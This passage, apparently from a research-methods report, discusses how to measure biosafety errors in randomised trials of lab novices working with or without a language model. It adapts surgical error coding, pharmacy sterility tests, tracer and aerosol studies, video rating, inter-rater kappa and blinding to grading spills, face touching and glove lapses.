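Researchers have also used the method in randomised trials. *2D versus 3D laparoscopic total mesorectal excision* compared two kinds of camera display in 77 operations. Reviewers coded 380 hours of surgery and found 1,377 errors, with a median of 18 per operation in the 2D arm and 17 in the 3D arm. A finding of no difference is much stronger evidence when it is based on over a thousand errors than on two or three injuries. Half of the errors occurred outside the pelvic part of the operation, so reviewers who watched only that part would have missed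 them. Laboratory observers should likewise watch participants at the centrifuge and the sink as well as at the cabinet.

### What changes at the bench

OCHRA is designed to protect the patient, and the closest equivalent to a patient at a laboratory bench is the flask of cells. Observers who copied the method directly would record everything that harmed the cells but might ignore someone touching a phone with a used glove. In a laboratory, observers need to look for danger to the worker instead.

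Consequences are also less visible in a laboratory than in surgery, where a damaged blood vessel bleeds and the surgeon has to deal with it. A smear of culture on a phone is almost invisible and goes uncorrected, so an observer who looked for corrections would call the error inconsequential. It makes more sense to grade laboratory errors by where the material went or could have gone.

Even in surgery, researchers differ on which errors count as consequential. *3D laparoscopy does not reduce operative duration or errors* defines consequential errors as events that needed extra unplanned steps, but also includes any "deviation from the standard operative task". Tang and Cuschieri would count some of those deviations as inconsequential. Two teams could therefore use OCHRA on the same video and report different totals. A laboratory trial should publish its definitions in full for this reason.

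The category of procedural errors also needs some adjustment. Surgeons follow an established order of steps, but novices who devise their own method have no such order. Doing steps in the wrong order should therefore count as a safety error only if it affects safety, as when someone takes off their gloves before wiping up a spill.

### Grading harmless material

A trial might use hamster cells that have tested negative for pathogens. If the organisers grade events by what these cells could do to a person, nearly every event gets the same low grade, even a splash in the eye. They could instead grade events as if the cells were the hazardous material they stand in for. The splash would then be serious, but how serious would depend on which material the organisers had in mind.

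WHO's approach to risk separates the likelihood of an exposure from its consequences. An agent that can infect people in tiny doses, for example, makes an exposure worse but not more likely. The grades on the ladder can therefore describe what happened regardless of the agent used, and biosafety experts can then work out what the same events would have meant with a more dangerous one. To make this possible, observers should record whether the material could have reached the worker through the skin, eyes, mouth, lungs or a wound. If the agent spreads through the air, spatter from a pipette may matter more than a contaminated phone.

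Participants might fairly complain that they ignored a precaution because they knew the cells were harmless. The organisers can deal with this by telling everyone at the start to treat the cells as Risk Group 2 material. The University of Rhode Island's *Guidance on the Use of Human Primate and Mammalian Cell Lines* (2026) includes a similar arrangement, under which researchers must treat any human cell line as potentially contaminated, even if the supplier recommends only biosafety level 1.

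### Corrected errors and omissions

If a participant opens a flask on the bench, realises the mistake and closes it five seconds later, the observer should still count an error, because any droplets are already in the air. But the observer should also note the correction, since someone who notices after five seconds is safer than someone who carries on for ten minutes. A model might help mainly by making people notice their mistakes sooner, which a plain count of errors would not show.

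If a participant reaches for a phone with a used glove but stops before touching it, the observer should record no error. When a safety officer steps in, the observer should record the grade the event had reached and that the officer stopped it.

Omissions are harder to code because no event marks the moment when someone fails to act. Each required action therefore needs a deadline. For example, a participant has failed to wash their hands if they walk out of the door without doing so. The organisers also need a rule for counting prolonged omissions. Without one, an observer could count forty minutes without eye protection as one error or as forty. The simplest rule is to count one omission for each operation that required the protection.

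Observers need to look for omissions. Tang and Cuschieri describe a study in which 60 surgical trainees practised gallbladder removal in a laboratory. Leaving out important steps, doing steps in the wrong order and using too much force together accounted for 92% of the consequential errors. An observer who looked only for clumsy movements would probably have missed many of the errors.

### Credit for a good response

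Dealing well with a culture spill is a useful skill, and the sheet should record it separately from the grade of the spill. If a good response improved that grade, ten spills with perfect responses could score the same as no spills. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* describes a study by Fecso and colleagues that made this separation in surgery, with separate counts of errors, the events that followed and the surgeons' attempts to correct them.

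For a spill, the observer could check whether the participant warned people nearby, kept the material from spreading, changed any contaminated gloves and reported the incident. Whoever cleans up must also leave the disinfectant on long enough to work. The University of Montana allows only people with suitable training and equipment to clean up infectious spills, so a novice who steps back and calls the safety officer should get full credit, even though the officer does the cleaning.

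Participants who never spill anything will have no score for recovery. Comparing only those who do would also weaken the protection of random assignment, because the people who spill in one arm may differ from those who spill in the other. The organisers could avoid both problems by staging a spill of dyed water for every participant.

### A session coded from start to finish

In this invented session, a participant passages hamster cells with advice from a model on her phone. CDC's *Working with Human, NHP and Other Mammalian Cells and Tissues*, an appendix to the previous edition of the American manual, describes the risk of infection from cell cultures as generally low, but higher for cells from humans and other primates. Hamster cells are therefore a sensible choice for a study whose organisers expect mistakes. They have told everyone to follow BSL-2 practices.

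| Minute | What happened | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | She leaves her notebook on the front grille of the cabinet. | 1 | The notebook weakens the airflow, but nothing has released any droplets yet. |
| 9 | She reaches over an open bottle of fresh growth medium. | None | This endangers only the sample, so it goes in the separate column. |
| 12 | She forces the last drop of culture out of a pipette, and it spatters. | 2 | The notebook is still on the grille, so droplets could drift out towards her. |
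| 16 | A drop lands inside the cabinet. She disinfects the surface and waits for the required time. | None | The material stayed in the cabinet, and she followed the written practice. |
| 21 | She reaches for her phone with a used glove, stops, takes off her gloves and washes her hands before picking it up. | None | She corrected herself before making an error. |
| 27 | Wearing new gloves that have since touched the culture flask, she scrolls through the model's answer. | 2 | She will later hold the phone with bare hands. |
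| 33 | She carries a loosely capped tube to the centrifuge and drops it. Culture spills on the floor. She warns her neighbour, steps back and calls the safety officer. | 3 | Material has left containment. She gets full credit for her response, but the grade stays the same. |
| 48 | She takes off her gloves, picks up the phone and leaves without washing her hands. | 2 | Her bare hands have just touched the phone that she used at minute 27. |

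The entry for minute 12 is perhaps the hardest to code. Forcing liquid out of a pipette is normally a grade 1 error in a working cabinet, but the notebook on the grille has already weakened the cabinet's protection. Observers therefore have to remember what happened earlier and grade each act under the conditions at that moment. Similarly, at minute 48, the failure to wash would be grade 1 if the phone were clean. Observers record the notebook only once, however long it stays on the grille.

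At minute 33 the observer records one event, even though the participant both failed to use a sealed cup and dropped the tube. The observer gives the event the highest grade it reached and notes the cause. If the observer had seen culture splash onto the participant's bare ankle, the event would have been grade 4.

The session produces one grade 1 event, three grade 2 events and one grade 3 event. The new flask contains plenty of living cells, so the session would count as a success if only the product were tested. If the organisers had defined safe completion as finishing with no event above grade 2, she would fail because she dropped the tube. If she had not dropped it, she would have passed despite three acts in 48 minutes that risked exposure, so the organisers would also need to limit the number of grade 2 events.

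## Detecting contamination with physical tests

In the invented session, the observer graded the phone as a hazard because the participant scrolled it with a glove that had touched the culture flask. Nobody saw any culture on the screen. If the organisers had put a fluorescent dye in the flask, they could have checked the phone under an ultraviolet lamp, as well as her bare hands at the door. Dye on her palm would have raised the event from grade 2 to grade 4, a confirmed exposure.

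Physical tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what counts as careful work. But they show only where material ended up, so they miss any error made with a glove that happens to be clean. A trial therefore needs observers as well.

### Tests on the sample

Some tests show whether unwanted organisms or cells got into the experiment.

| Test | What the tester does | Result | What it detects | What it misses |
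|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterility check | Puts a little of the culture in nutrient broth or on a nutrient plate and keeps it warm for several days | Cloudy broth, or colonies on the plate | Common bacteria and fungi | Viruses, most mycoplasmas, stray human or animal cells |
| Mycoplasma test | Searches the culture for mycoplasma DNA | Present or absent | Bacteria too small to cloud a flask | Every other contaminant |
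| Cell-line identity test | Compares short repeated stretches of the cells' DNA with the record for that line | Match or mismatch | Swapped or mixed cell lines | Microbes, and small numbers of cells from another line |
| Blank control | Takes a flask without cells, or a tube without DNA, through the same steps | Any growth or signal | Contamination from handling, supplies or equipment | Which of these was the source |

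Mycoplasmas, tiny bacteria without a cell wall, can live in a culture for months without clouding it. Some species live in the human mouth and throat, so a participant who talks over an open flask can introduce them. They can also arrive with the supplied cells, so organisers have to test the cells before handing them out, or they may blame participants for the supplier's contamination.

An identity test is of little use when everyone grows the same cell line, as in the Active Site trial. If one person's cells get into a neighbour's flask, the DNA still matches the record. Organisers could give neighbours different human lines, but some are easier to grow, so they would have to balance the lines between the arms.

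Testing cultures would add little lab work. Participants in the Active Site trial already handed in tubes of live cells for counting, as Hong and colleagues describe, and a few drops from each tube would be enough for a sterility check and a mycoplasma test. The organisers would also need to test the flasks participants discarded. Otherwise the data would omit the worst cultures, and an arm whose participants quickly discarded cloudy flasks would appear to have less contamination than it did.

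### How a contaminated culture can pass

The viability count in the Active Site trial relied on trypan blue, a dye that enters dead cells but not living ones. Automated counters count objects about the size of a human cell. Most bacteria are roughly a tenth as wide, and mycoplasmas are smaller still, so the counters generally miss them. A culture could therefore meet the trial's 85% viability threshold with bacteria in it. Heavy contamination eventually kills the cells, but bacteria that got in an hour before the count would not have had time to.

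Antibiotics in a culture can delay the discovery of poor technique. A common mixture contains penicillin, which stops many bacteria from building their cell walls, and streptomycin, which interferes with how they make proteins. A few bacteria from a careless transfer may then die or grow too slowly to cloud the flask. Penicillin does not affect mycoplasmas, which have no cell wall, so a clear flask can still contain them. The antibiotics may also suppress bacterial growth in the sterility check, because the tester transfers some of the drugs with the sample.

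This could bias a comparison between the arms if participants choose their own supplies. If a model routinely suggests adding antibiotics and the web pages read in the internet arm mention them less often, the LLM arm would have fewer cloudy flasks even if its members' technique was no better. Organisers could ban antibiotics, but more cultures would then fail, which would change the trial's main outcome. It would be simpler to have each participant also handle a flask of antibiotic-free medium with no cells in it, as a test of technique.

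### Tests from the pharmacy

Pharmacists who prepare injections face a similar problem, because a contaminated drug can look clear and testing a dose uses it up. The US standard for preparing sterile drugs, chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, therefore requires tests of the people who prepare them.

In a media-fill test, a worker follows the steps for preparing a drug but replaces the ingredients with a sterile liquid that feeds microbes. The finished containers then go into an incubator. If one turns cloudy, the worker has probably let microbes in. In a gloved-fingertip test, the worker presses the fingertips and thumb of each gloved hand onto a nutrient plate, and someone later counts the colonies. A test straight after dressing shows whether the worker put the gloves on without contaminating the outside. A test after a media fill shows whether the gloves stayed clean during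 the work.

A trial could use both tests almost unchanged. Every participant, including those who never managed to grow a cell, would do the same exercise with the same liquid, so the arms would stay comparable. Participants should keep their usual resources during the test, because the trial is meant to measure how safely people work with a model's help. A second test without resources would show how much they had learned.

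The exercise needs enough transfers to reveal a difference between arms. If a person contaminates the liquid with probability p at each transfer, and the transfers are independent, the chance of failing by producing a cloudy container after n transfers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 20 transfers, a person with a 1% chance of contamination per transfer has an 18% chance of failing, and a person with a 2% chance per transfer has a 33% chance. In two arms of 77 people with these rates, organisers would expect about 14 and 26 failures. With a single transfer, they would expect about one failure in the first arm and one or two in the second, which is too few to tell the arms apart.

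Both tests can miss accidents because they are meant to protect the patient who receives the drug. In a laboratory, they therefore measure how well people protect the sample. The colonies on a fingertip plate mostly come from skin and dirty surfaces. Human cells from the flask would not grow there, so a glove covered in culture could pass. People also know when they are taking a media-fill test and probably work more carefully than usual.

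### Tracers on gloves and skin

To find out what reaches the worker, researchers put a harmless marker where the hazardous material would be and then look for it on skin and clothes. Much of this work concerns hospital staff taking off protective equipment, which is risky because the outside of a glove or gown may be contaminated. *Contamination of Health Care Personnel During Removal of Personal Protective Equipment* (2015) surveyed how often and where staff contaminated themselves and tested whether an intervention reduced the contamination. The study ran from October 2014 to March 2015 and was quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers did not assign people to groups at random. An uplift trial could use the same kind of measurement with random assignment.

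*Virus Transfer from Personal Protective Equipment to Healthcare Employees' Skin and Clothing* describes an unusually thorough procedure. The researchers marked volunteers' equipment with beads that glow under ultraviolet light and with MS2, a virus that infects bacteria and is harmless to people. They placed 10,000 infectious virus particles at each of five sites, including the goggles and the palm of one glove. The volunteers took a mannequin's blood pressure and then removed the equipment according to official instructions. The researchers then massaged each of the volunteers' hands in a bag of liquid for a minute and measured the virus in the liquid.

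The glowing beads quickly show where contamination landed, while the virus can reveal amounts too small to see. Therkorn, Drewry and colleagues (2019), in *Development and Comparison of Complementary Methods*, point out that fluorescent tracers cannot detect contaminants as small as a pathogen, or contaminants in the air a person breathes. They developed an alternative that uses plastic spheres two thousandths of a millimetre across, which they collected by swabbing skin and sampling the air near the face. A trial that checked for contamination only by looking for a glow under a lamp would therefore record some contaminated people as clean.

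The choice of virus can also change the result. *Infection prevention and control measures for Ebola and Marburg disease*, a set of reviews from 2026, describes a study of hospital workers who followed a 16-step removal procedure and cleaned their gloves with either chlorine spray or alcohol rub. The researchers found none of one marker virus, Φ6, on anyone. For another, MS2, the results ranged from 800 fewer contaminated workers per 1,000 with chlorine than with alcohol to 200 more, depending on where the researchers looked. The reviewers rate this evidence as very uncertain. A plausible explanation for the difference between the viruses is that disinfectants easily destroy Φ6's fatty outer layer, which MS2 lacks. Organisers who used only Φ6 might conclude that everyone had worked safely. They should choose the marker and the parts of the body to test before the trial, so that nobody can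 later pick the combination that gives the most interesting difference.

In a trial like Active Site's, MS2 could also ruin participants' experiments, because it infects some strains of *E. coli*, the bacterium they grow to copy DNA. Fluorescent beads avoid this problem.

The position of the marker determines what a trial measures. A marker on the outside of a glove shows how well people remove a dirty glove. *A Bacteriophage-Based Validation of a Personal Protective Equipment Doffing Procedure* (Burke, Berryhill and colleagues, 2023) used viruses of the same general kind to check a removal procedure for staff who treat patients with diseases such as Ebola. A marker in the flask shows whether the glove gets dirty and whether the material travels any further. The second arrangement is closer to a real accident, but participants who spill nothing provide little information about glove removal.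 A trial could use both, with a staged glove removal for everyone at the end.

### Benches, phones and air

Surface swabs can show whether material from the experiment has reached a bench, phone or door handle. The tester wipes a marked area with a moist swab, then tries to grow what it picked up or tests it for DNA. Hamster cells suit DNA testing better than human cells, because hamster DNA on a phone probably came from the experiment, while human DNA could have come from the phone's owner. A positive DNA test doesn't show that the material was dangerous when someone touched it, because DNA can survive after disinfectant has killed the cells.

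The cheapest tool for detecting contamination in the air is a settle plate, an open dish of nutrient jelly that collects whatever falls onto it. It misses fine droplets that stay in the air. An active sampler pulls in a known volume of air, so researchers can calculate a concentration. *Aerosol Production During Blood and Urine Pre-analytical Processing and Handling* used both to study work in a hospital laboratory. The researchers filled blood tubes with a bacterium that forms red colonies, which distinguish it from the ordinary bacteria in a room. They put five settle plates on the bench and ran an air sampler while they opened, spun and emptied the tubes. They also filled three tubes with sterile broth as controls. Preparation, sampling and reading took six hours of work, which is manageable for a staged exercise but not for every session of an eight-week trial.

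### What spills release

Air measurements can also help organisers grade errors, because how bad an accident looks is a poor guide to what it releases. Pottage, Ngabo and colleagues (2022), in *Microbial Aerosols Generated from Standard Microbiological Laboratory Procedures*, tested 36 procedures with harmless bacterial spores. They worked in a cabinet with the airflow switched off so that nearby samplers would collect what the work released, and they added a fluorescent dye to count splashes. Knocking over a tube containing 5 millilitres of liquid, which an observer would surely record, put no more spores into the air than the background level. Flicking open the lid of a small snap-cap tube, which an observer might not even notice, released more spores than any other procedure, at 8,000 per cubic metre in the researchers' risk assessment. It also left about 105 splashes, compared with 170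 for dropping a tube.

Pottage and colleagues also calculated how many spores a worker would inhale. They multiplied the concentration by the minutes of exposure and the volume of air breathed each minute, then divided by the cabinet's protection factor. Five minutes beside the snap-cap tube on an open bench gives 8,000 × 5 × 0.015 = 600 spores. A working cabinet has a protection factor of 100,000, which reduces the dose to 0.006. This is a good reason to grade the same act as more serious on the bench than in the cabinet. The calculation leaves out splashes but probably overstates the inhaled dose, because the samplers were so close to the work.

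Larger accidents can release more microbes into the air than a toppled tube. *Three Experimental Common High-Risk Procedures* estimates about 1,000 colony-forming units (microbes able to grow into a colony) per cubic metre for a dropped culture bottle. Ravnholdt, Ratnesar-Shumate and Santarpia (2025), in *A Review of Accidental Aerosol Generation in Laboratories and Laboratory-associated Infections*, describe a study in which Bennett and Parks staged accidents and measured the results with three types of air sampler. Dropping a large bottle and running a centrifuge with a spill inside were among the worst accidents. One type of sampler gave higher concentrations than the other two, so a trial would need to use the same type in both arms.

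Researchers also need to use liquids of equal concentration when comparing actions. In *Virology laboratory biohazards*, Ravnholdt, Ackerman and colleagues (2026) measured the virus MS2 in the air of a closed chamber. They found about 170,000 infectious particles per litre after dropping an open plate and about 14 after ordinary pipetting, a roughly 12,000-fold difference. But the liquid in the dropped plate contained 800 times as much virus per millilitre. If the amount in the air rises in proportion to the amount in the liquid, the accident itself accounts for about a 15-fold difference. The researchers had also screened 11 actions with a fluorescent dye, mostly at the same concentration. Dropped plates again released the most each time and ordinary pipetting the least, but every action released a measurable amount.

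Beginners seem to release more microbes into the air than experienced workers. In a 2014 experiment by Pottage's group, summarised in the 2025 review, novices produced an average of 14.7 colony-forming units per cubic metre while diluting and plating samples, compared with 9.9 for experienced scientists. The difference is about 50%, but both figures are small. In the group's later study, readings below 12.9 were indistinguishable from background. A gap that size would be hard to detect with an air sampler in a crowded trial room, and the gap between two groups of novices is likely to be smaller. Organisers would probably learn more by using the published measurements to decide how seriously to grade each act.

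### Shared equipment, secrecy and blinding

A sample can test positive because of a mistake by someone other than the person who handed it in. If one of ten people contaminates a shared bottle of medium, all ten flasks may turn cloudy. Organisers can give everyone their own small bottles and keep an unopened one from each batch as a blank. Hong and colleagues ran a morning session and an afternoon session, and with that timetable an afternoon bench swab could pick up contamination left in the morning. Swabbing benches at the start and end of each session would help to show which session the contamination came from.

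Contamination can also come from the room itself. The Active Site arms worked in separate spaces, so mould in one ventilation system could make the arm working there look careless. Organisers could put out settle plates while the rooms are empty, and have the arms swap rooms halfway through.

Tracers raise a different problem, because participants who know about them may change how they work. *A pilot study to assess use of fluorescent lotion* (Alhmidi, Koganti and colleagues, 2016) used a glowing lotion and MS2 on a mannequin to see how contamination spread before and after ten hospital workers were trained in protective equipment. The lotion is useful for teaching because it lets people see their own mistakes, but in a trial this could change the behaviour being measured. Someone who sees her wrist glow in week two will probably take her gloves off more carefully in week three. Organisers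 could tell everyone beforehand that some sessions involve a harmless tracer, without saying which, and withhold the results until the trial ends.

The people who read the tests should not know which arm a sample came from, since a faint smear on a plate is easy to interpret either way. Coding the samples hides this for plates and swabs. Staff can photograph glowing hands against a plain background and have someone else score the pictures. Laboratories should also test both arms' samples together, because plates and reagents vary from batch to batch. The samples can still be processed one volunteer at a time, as in the study with the massaged hands, where the researchers decontaminated the cabinet between volunteers. Doing this in random order would make any remaining carry-over as likely to affect one arm as the other.

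Organisers can measure a test's error rates by hiding some clean samples and some deliberately contaminated ones among the rest. Suppose the test detects 80% of contaminated samples and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If 10% of samples in one arm and 20% in the other are truly contaminated, the test will be positive for 12.5% and 20%, so a doubling will look like a 60% increase. To recover the true rates, the organisers can subtract 5 percentage points from each observed rate and divide by 0.75, the difference between 80% and 5%.

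## Observing how participants handle material

Only an observer or a camera can catch safety errors that leave no trace for a swab or a lamp to detect. For example, a participant might open a flask on the bench and move the cells without a splash, or work without eye protection when nothing spatters.

### What observers saw in working laboratories

Experienced workers often make errors that leave no trace. In 21 BSL-2 laboratories, two researchers watched 93 people as they grew and infected cells, harvested virus, prepared media and processed tissue. They counted 396 touches to the face, an average of 2.6 an hour. Of the 93 workers, 67 touched their face at least once, and the highest rate was 16 touches an hour. Of all the touches, 44.9% were to the nose, 36.9% to the forehead, and less than 6% to the mouth and eyes combined.

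At that average rate, one hour of footage from each participant in a trial the size of Active Site's would contain about 400 touches.

Observers also need to record where each touch lands. *Effect of Wearing a Face Mask on Hand-to-Face Contact by Children* reports a randomised trial in a simulated school. Children touched their faces 88.2 times an hour with masks and 88.7 times without, so a count of all touches showed no effect. But the masked children touched the moist linings of the eyes, nose and mouth 4.2 times an hour, and the others 26.8 times. In a laboratory, the observer should also note whether the hand was gloved and what it had last touched.

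The laboratory workers who thought an infection would be more serious touched their faces less often. Each extra point on a scale of perceived severity was associated with 0.41 fewer touches an hour, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.27). This slightly supports the idea that harmless materials make people less careful. Rates also differed between laboratories, perhaps because people copy their colleagues. If each trial arm has its own room, one careless or careful person could influence the whole arm.

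### Live observers, video, logs and self-report

Organisers can collect evidence about behaviour in four main ways.

| Method | Detects well | Tends to miss | Main distortion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live observer | Spills, and movement between bench, centrifuge and sink | Brief acts while the observer looks elsewhere | People take more care, and the observer usually knows the arm | A trained person for every few participants |
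| Recorded video | Brief or repeated acts, and how long they last | Anything behind a body or outside the frame | People may take more care, at least at first | Hours of review for each session |
| Incident log | Rare, conspicuous events | Minor or embarrassing lapses | Some people report more readily than others | Minutes for each event |
| Self-report | Reasons for an act, and events nobody else saw | Lapses the person did not notice | People overstate their own care | Minutes for each session |

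Self-report is the cheapest method but a poor measure of error rates. Researchers observed 93 BSL-2 workers from 21 university laboratories, very likely the same people as in the face-touching study, and also asked them about their habits. The workers said they removed their gloves on 73.7% of exits from the laboratory, but observers saw them do it on 43.0%. They said they washed their hands on 35.5% of exits, but observers saw them do it on 8.2%. A questionnaire alone would have overestimated handwashing about fourfold.

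The overstatement might also differ between arms. If a model keeps mentioning handwashing, people in the LLM arm will know the right answer, whether or not they wash their hands. Questionnaires are more useful for finding out what a participant was thinking, for example whether she knew the phone was dirty when she picked it up.

Incident logs depend on people's willingness to report. In a survey that gave laboratory workers hypothetical choices, the effort of reporting an incident, the possible negative consequences and the chance that someone else had noticed all affected how likely they were to report it. In one uplift trial, Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. A participant on such terms who spilled some culture might keep quiet for fear of losing money. Organisers can tell participants in writing that reporting an accident will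 not affect their pay or their place in the trial.

A model could also change what gets into the log. Chatbots tend to tell people who mention a spill to report it, which is good advice but could make the LLM arm look worse. Suppose the LLM arm has 50 spills and reports 60% of them, while the internet arm has 60 spills and reports 40%. The log will contain 30 spills from the LLM arm and 24 from the internet arm, even though the LLM arm had fewer. Organisers can check for this by finding spills on video and seeing what share of them each arm reported.

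Live observation doesn't depend on participants' honesty, but observers can track only a limited amount at once. In *Is Face and Mask Touching a Real Struggle During the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, four investigators with checklists observed 204 medical students in groups of three to nine. They watched each group for 15 minutes and multiplied the counts by four to get hourly rates. This is reasonable for estimating a group's average but unreliable for individuals, because a student who touched her face once in 15 minutes was recorded as touching it four times an hour. Laboratory observers would have more kinds of errors to look for and could probably follow only one or two people well.

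Video lets reviewers stop and rewind, so they can measure things that a live observer would struggle to record. Oh, Ryu and Yang (2021), in *Hand-to-face contact behaviors during indoor activities in daily life among Korean adults*, filmed 30 people for two hours each, counted their touches and recorded how long each one lasted. The two reviewers had three training sessions before they began, and the researchers had some of the footage reviewed again as a check.

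The drawback of video is the time it takes to review. If two raters each watched all 22,600 hours of the Active Site trial at normal speed, they would spend about 45,000 hours in total, or more than twenty person-years of full-time work. A random 5% sample would take about 2,260 hours in total, a little over one person-year. If participants touched their faces as often as the BSL-2 workers did, the sample would contain nearly 3,000 touches.

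The same sample would be almost useless for rare events. If someone spilled culture outside the cabinet once in every 500 hours, there would be about 45 spills in the whole trial and about two in the sample. It therefore makes sense to estimate common errors from sampled video and to use a log for spills and injuries. Organisers should keep all the footage so that a reviewer can see what led up to each logged event.

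### Counting errors on video in a randomised trial

Surgical researchers showed more than twenty years ago that counting errors on video can reveal a difference between two randomised groups. *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues, 2002) reports a study of 16 trainee surgeons at Yale. Eight practised on a virtual-reality simulator until they matched scores set by experienced surgeons, and the other eight had only the usual training. Each trainee then removed a gallbladder, supervised by a senior surgeon who did not know which training the trainee had received.

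Two surgeons independently watched the videos without sound and without knowing who was operating. For each minute, they marked which predefined errors had occurred, such as burning the wrong tissue or letting an instrument drift out of view. The simulator group averaged 1.19 errors per operation, and the other group averaged 7.38.

The researchers prepared by watching archived operations, listing possible errors and keeping eight, leaving out any that a viewer would have to infer. *The impact of virtual reality simulation training on operative performance*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found only two trials that reported surgical errors, and both used these eight definitions. A laboratory trial that published equally clear definitions might save the next team a lot of work.

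Organisers of a laboratory trial would need to change some details. One of the eight errors was a lack of progress, which occurred 0.25 times per operation in the simulator group and 2.19 times in the other group. This accounts for nearly a third of the difference between the groups, but slow work at a bench is not in itself dangerous. The minute-by-minute method also counts each error at most once per minute, so someone who taps a phone five times in a minute with a dirty glove would score the same as someone who taps it once. This matters little if the first tap does most of the harm, but the method would understate face touching.

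### Why good agreement can look poor

If two raters record different errors from the same footage, the counts depend on the rater. Seymour and colleagues reported that their raters gave the same answer on an average of 91% of judgments. This measure, called raw agreement, can easily be high when errors are rare, because both raters record nothing most of the time.

Suppose that two raters each judge 1,000 steps. Each flags 20 steps as errors, but they flag only 10 of the same ones.

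| | Rater B flags an error | Rater B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags an error | 10 | 10 |
| Rater A does not | 10 | 970 |

They agree on 980 of the 1,000 steps, so raw agreement is 98%. But two people who each flagged 20 steps at random would also agree on about 96.1% of the steps on average. The chance that both would flag a given step is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the chance that neither would is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604.

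Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that the raters could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the lower figure is less misleading, since each rater missed half of what the other flagged. If each rater had flagged 500 of the 1,000 steps and they had still agreed on 980, kappa would have been 0.96.

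Kappa depends on how common errors are as well as on how accurate the raters are, so a low kappa does not necessarily mean that the raters are bad at their job. Suppose that the 1,000 steps contained 20 errors, and that each rater independently caught 14 of them and wrongly flagged 6 correct steps. This would produce almost exactly the table above. If the same raters watched a participant who made 200 errors in 1,000 steps, kappa would rise to about 0.62, even though raw agreement would fall to about 91%. Organisers should publish the full table of agreements along with kappa, so that readers can see how many of the flagged errors both raters found.

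Two raters can also catch errors that one would miss. In the example, each catches 14 of the 20 real errors, but together they catch about 18 and wrongly flag about 12 correct steps. A third person can review the steps they disagree on, which is much quicker than watching everything again.

How organisers divide the footage can also affect agreement. Using ten-second intervals instead of one-minute intervals would raise raw agreement without anyone watching more carefully, because there would be many more intervals in which nothing happened.

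### Hiding the arm from the raters

Raters who know which participants had a model may see what they expect to see, and hiding this information from them is harder with a video than with a coded tube. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the arms worked in separate rooms, so a rater who learned to recognise a wall or a door would know the arm in every later video of that room. A chat window on a screen would also reveal the arm.

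Participants' behaviour can also reveal which arm of the trial they are in. Someone who photographs a flask and then reads for a minute is probably asking a model about it. A remark such as "it says to spin them again" would also be a strong clue.

Organisers could fit both rooms with the same benches and plain backdrops, place cameras so that they don't show the screens, and remove the sound. These measures can hide things that raters need to see or hear. A camera pointed only at the cabinet misses the sink and the centrifuge, and blurring faces to protect privacy would prevent raters from counting face touches. Without sound, raters can't hear a participant warn a neighbour after a spill, which earns credit on the scoring sheet.

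The surgical trial had a similar problem, because raters could not always tell from silent video when the senior surgeon had taken over. The raters scored the silent footage first, and the researchers then used the sound from flagged videos to score the takeovers. A laboratory trial could likewise complete the main scoring, then have one person listen only to the clips that show a spill.

At the end, organisers can ask the raters to guess each participant's arm. If the guesses are right about half the time, the disguise probably worked. Live observers will nearly always know the arm, but moving them between rooms on a random schedule at least prevents one strict observer from watching only one arm.

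### How being watched changes behaviour

The BSL-2 workers washed their hands on only about one exit in twelve, even though they had agreed to take part in a study and researchers were watching them. They would probably have washed even less often if no one had been watching. Researchers often hide the purpose of an observation for this reason. In *Face-touching*, Kwok and McLaws (2013) invited medical students to be filmed during a lecture without telling them what the study was about, and two researchers then independently counted face touches on the video.

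The effect of being watched is hard to isolate. In *Can Face- and Smartphone-Touching Behaviors Be Altered with Personal Hygiene Reminders*, researchers filmed 80 medical students for an hour without telling them about the experiment. They then told them about it, gave them a ten-minute hygiene reminder and filmed them for another hour. Any change could have come from the reminder, from knowing about the camera or from having already sat there for an hour.

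An uplift trial could separate these effects better by filming every session and sending live observers to a randomly chosen subset. Raters would then compare the errors on video from sessions with and without an observer. This would show how much an observer changes participants' behaviour, but not how much the camera does.

Participants need to consent to filming, but organisers don't have to give them the list of errors. Seymour and colleagues showed every trainee a video that defined the errors, then tested them on it. This was sensible in a trial of manual skill, because everyone knew what good work looked like and the groups differed in how they had practised. In an uplift trial, the same briefing would give the internet arm much of the safety advice that a model might have provided. Organisers could instead say that they are recording how people work, and explain the details afterwards.

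### When an observer has to step in

A live observer who sees a participant about to do something dangerous has to intervene, even though this interrupts the event the trial is meant to measure. If the observer catches a tilting flask, nobody will know whether it would have spilled. A warning also teaches the participant, who may then make the same error less often in later sessions.

The surgical trial faced the same problem, because the patient's safety came first. If a trainee was going wrong and did not respond to spoken instructions, a senior surgeon took over one or both instruments, and the researchers counted each takeover as an error. There were six takeovers, all in the group without simulator training. Ignoring them would have given trainees credit for operations that someone else had partly rescued.

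In the published discussion of the trial, Seymour acknowledged that surgeons inevitably differ in how soon they intervene. The team met beforehand to agree on a common standard, and it helped that the surgeons did not know how each trainee had prepared. A laboratory safety officer will usually know which arm a participant is in, and may step in sooner if she expects chatbot users to be careless, or later if she expects the chatbot to warn them.

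A written threshold for intervening would reduce this problem. For example, officers might always stop someone who is about to touch an eye with a contaminated glove or carry an open flask through the room, but say nothing about a notebook on the cabinet grille. Harmless materials make it ethically easier to let minor errors continue, which is another reason to choose them. Even so, organisers should not delay an intervention to see how an accident would turn out. The officer should protect people, and someone else should score the event from the video.

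Video reviewers also have a duty to report unsafe habits. If a rater notices in week two that a participant regularly leaves with contaminated gloves in his pocket, somebody needs to tell him. If all the scoring waits until the trial is over, the habit might continue for six more weeks, so it would be better for a safety officer to look through some footage each week and log any resulting warning.

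### Whether software can score the footage

Automated scoring would let reviewers check every session instead of a sample. In *LabOS*, Cong, Smerkous and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which a researcher wears camera glasses while an AI model compares the video with a written protocol. To test how well models understand such footage, they had seven researchers record more than 200 sessions. Five experts marked the errors and labelled them by type, including breaches of sterile technique, steps that didn't match the protocol and wrong timing.

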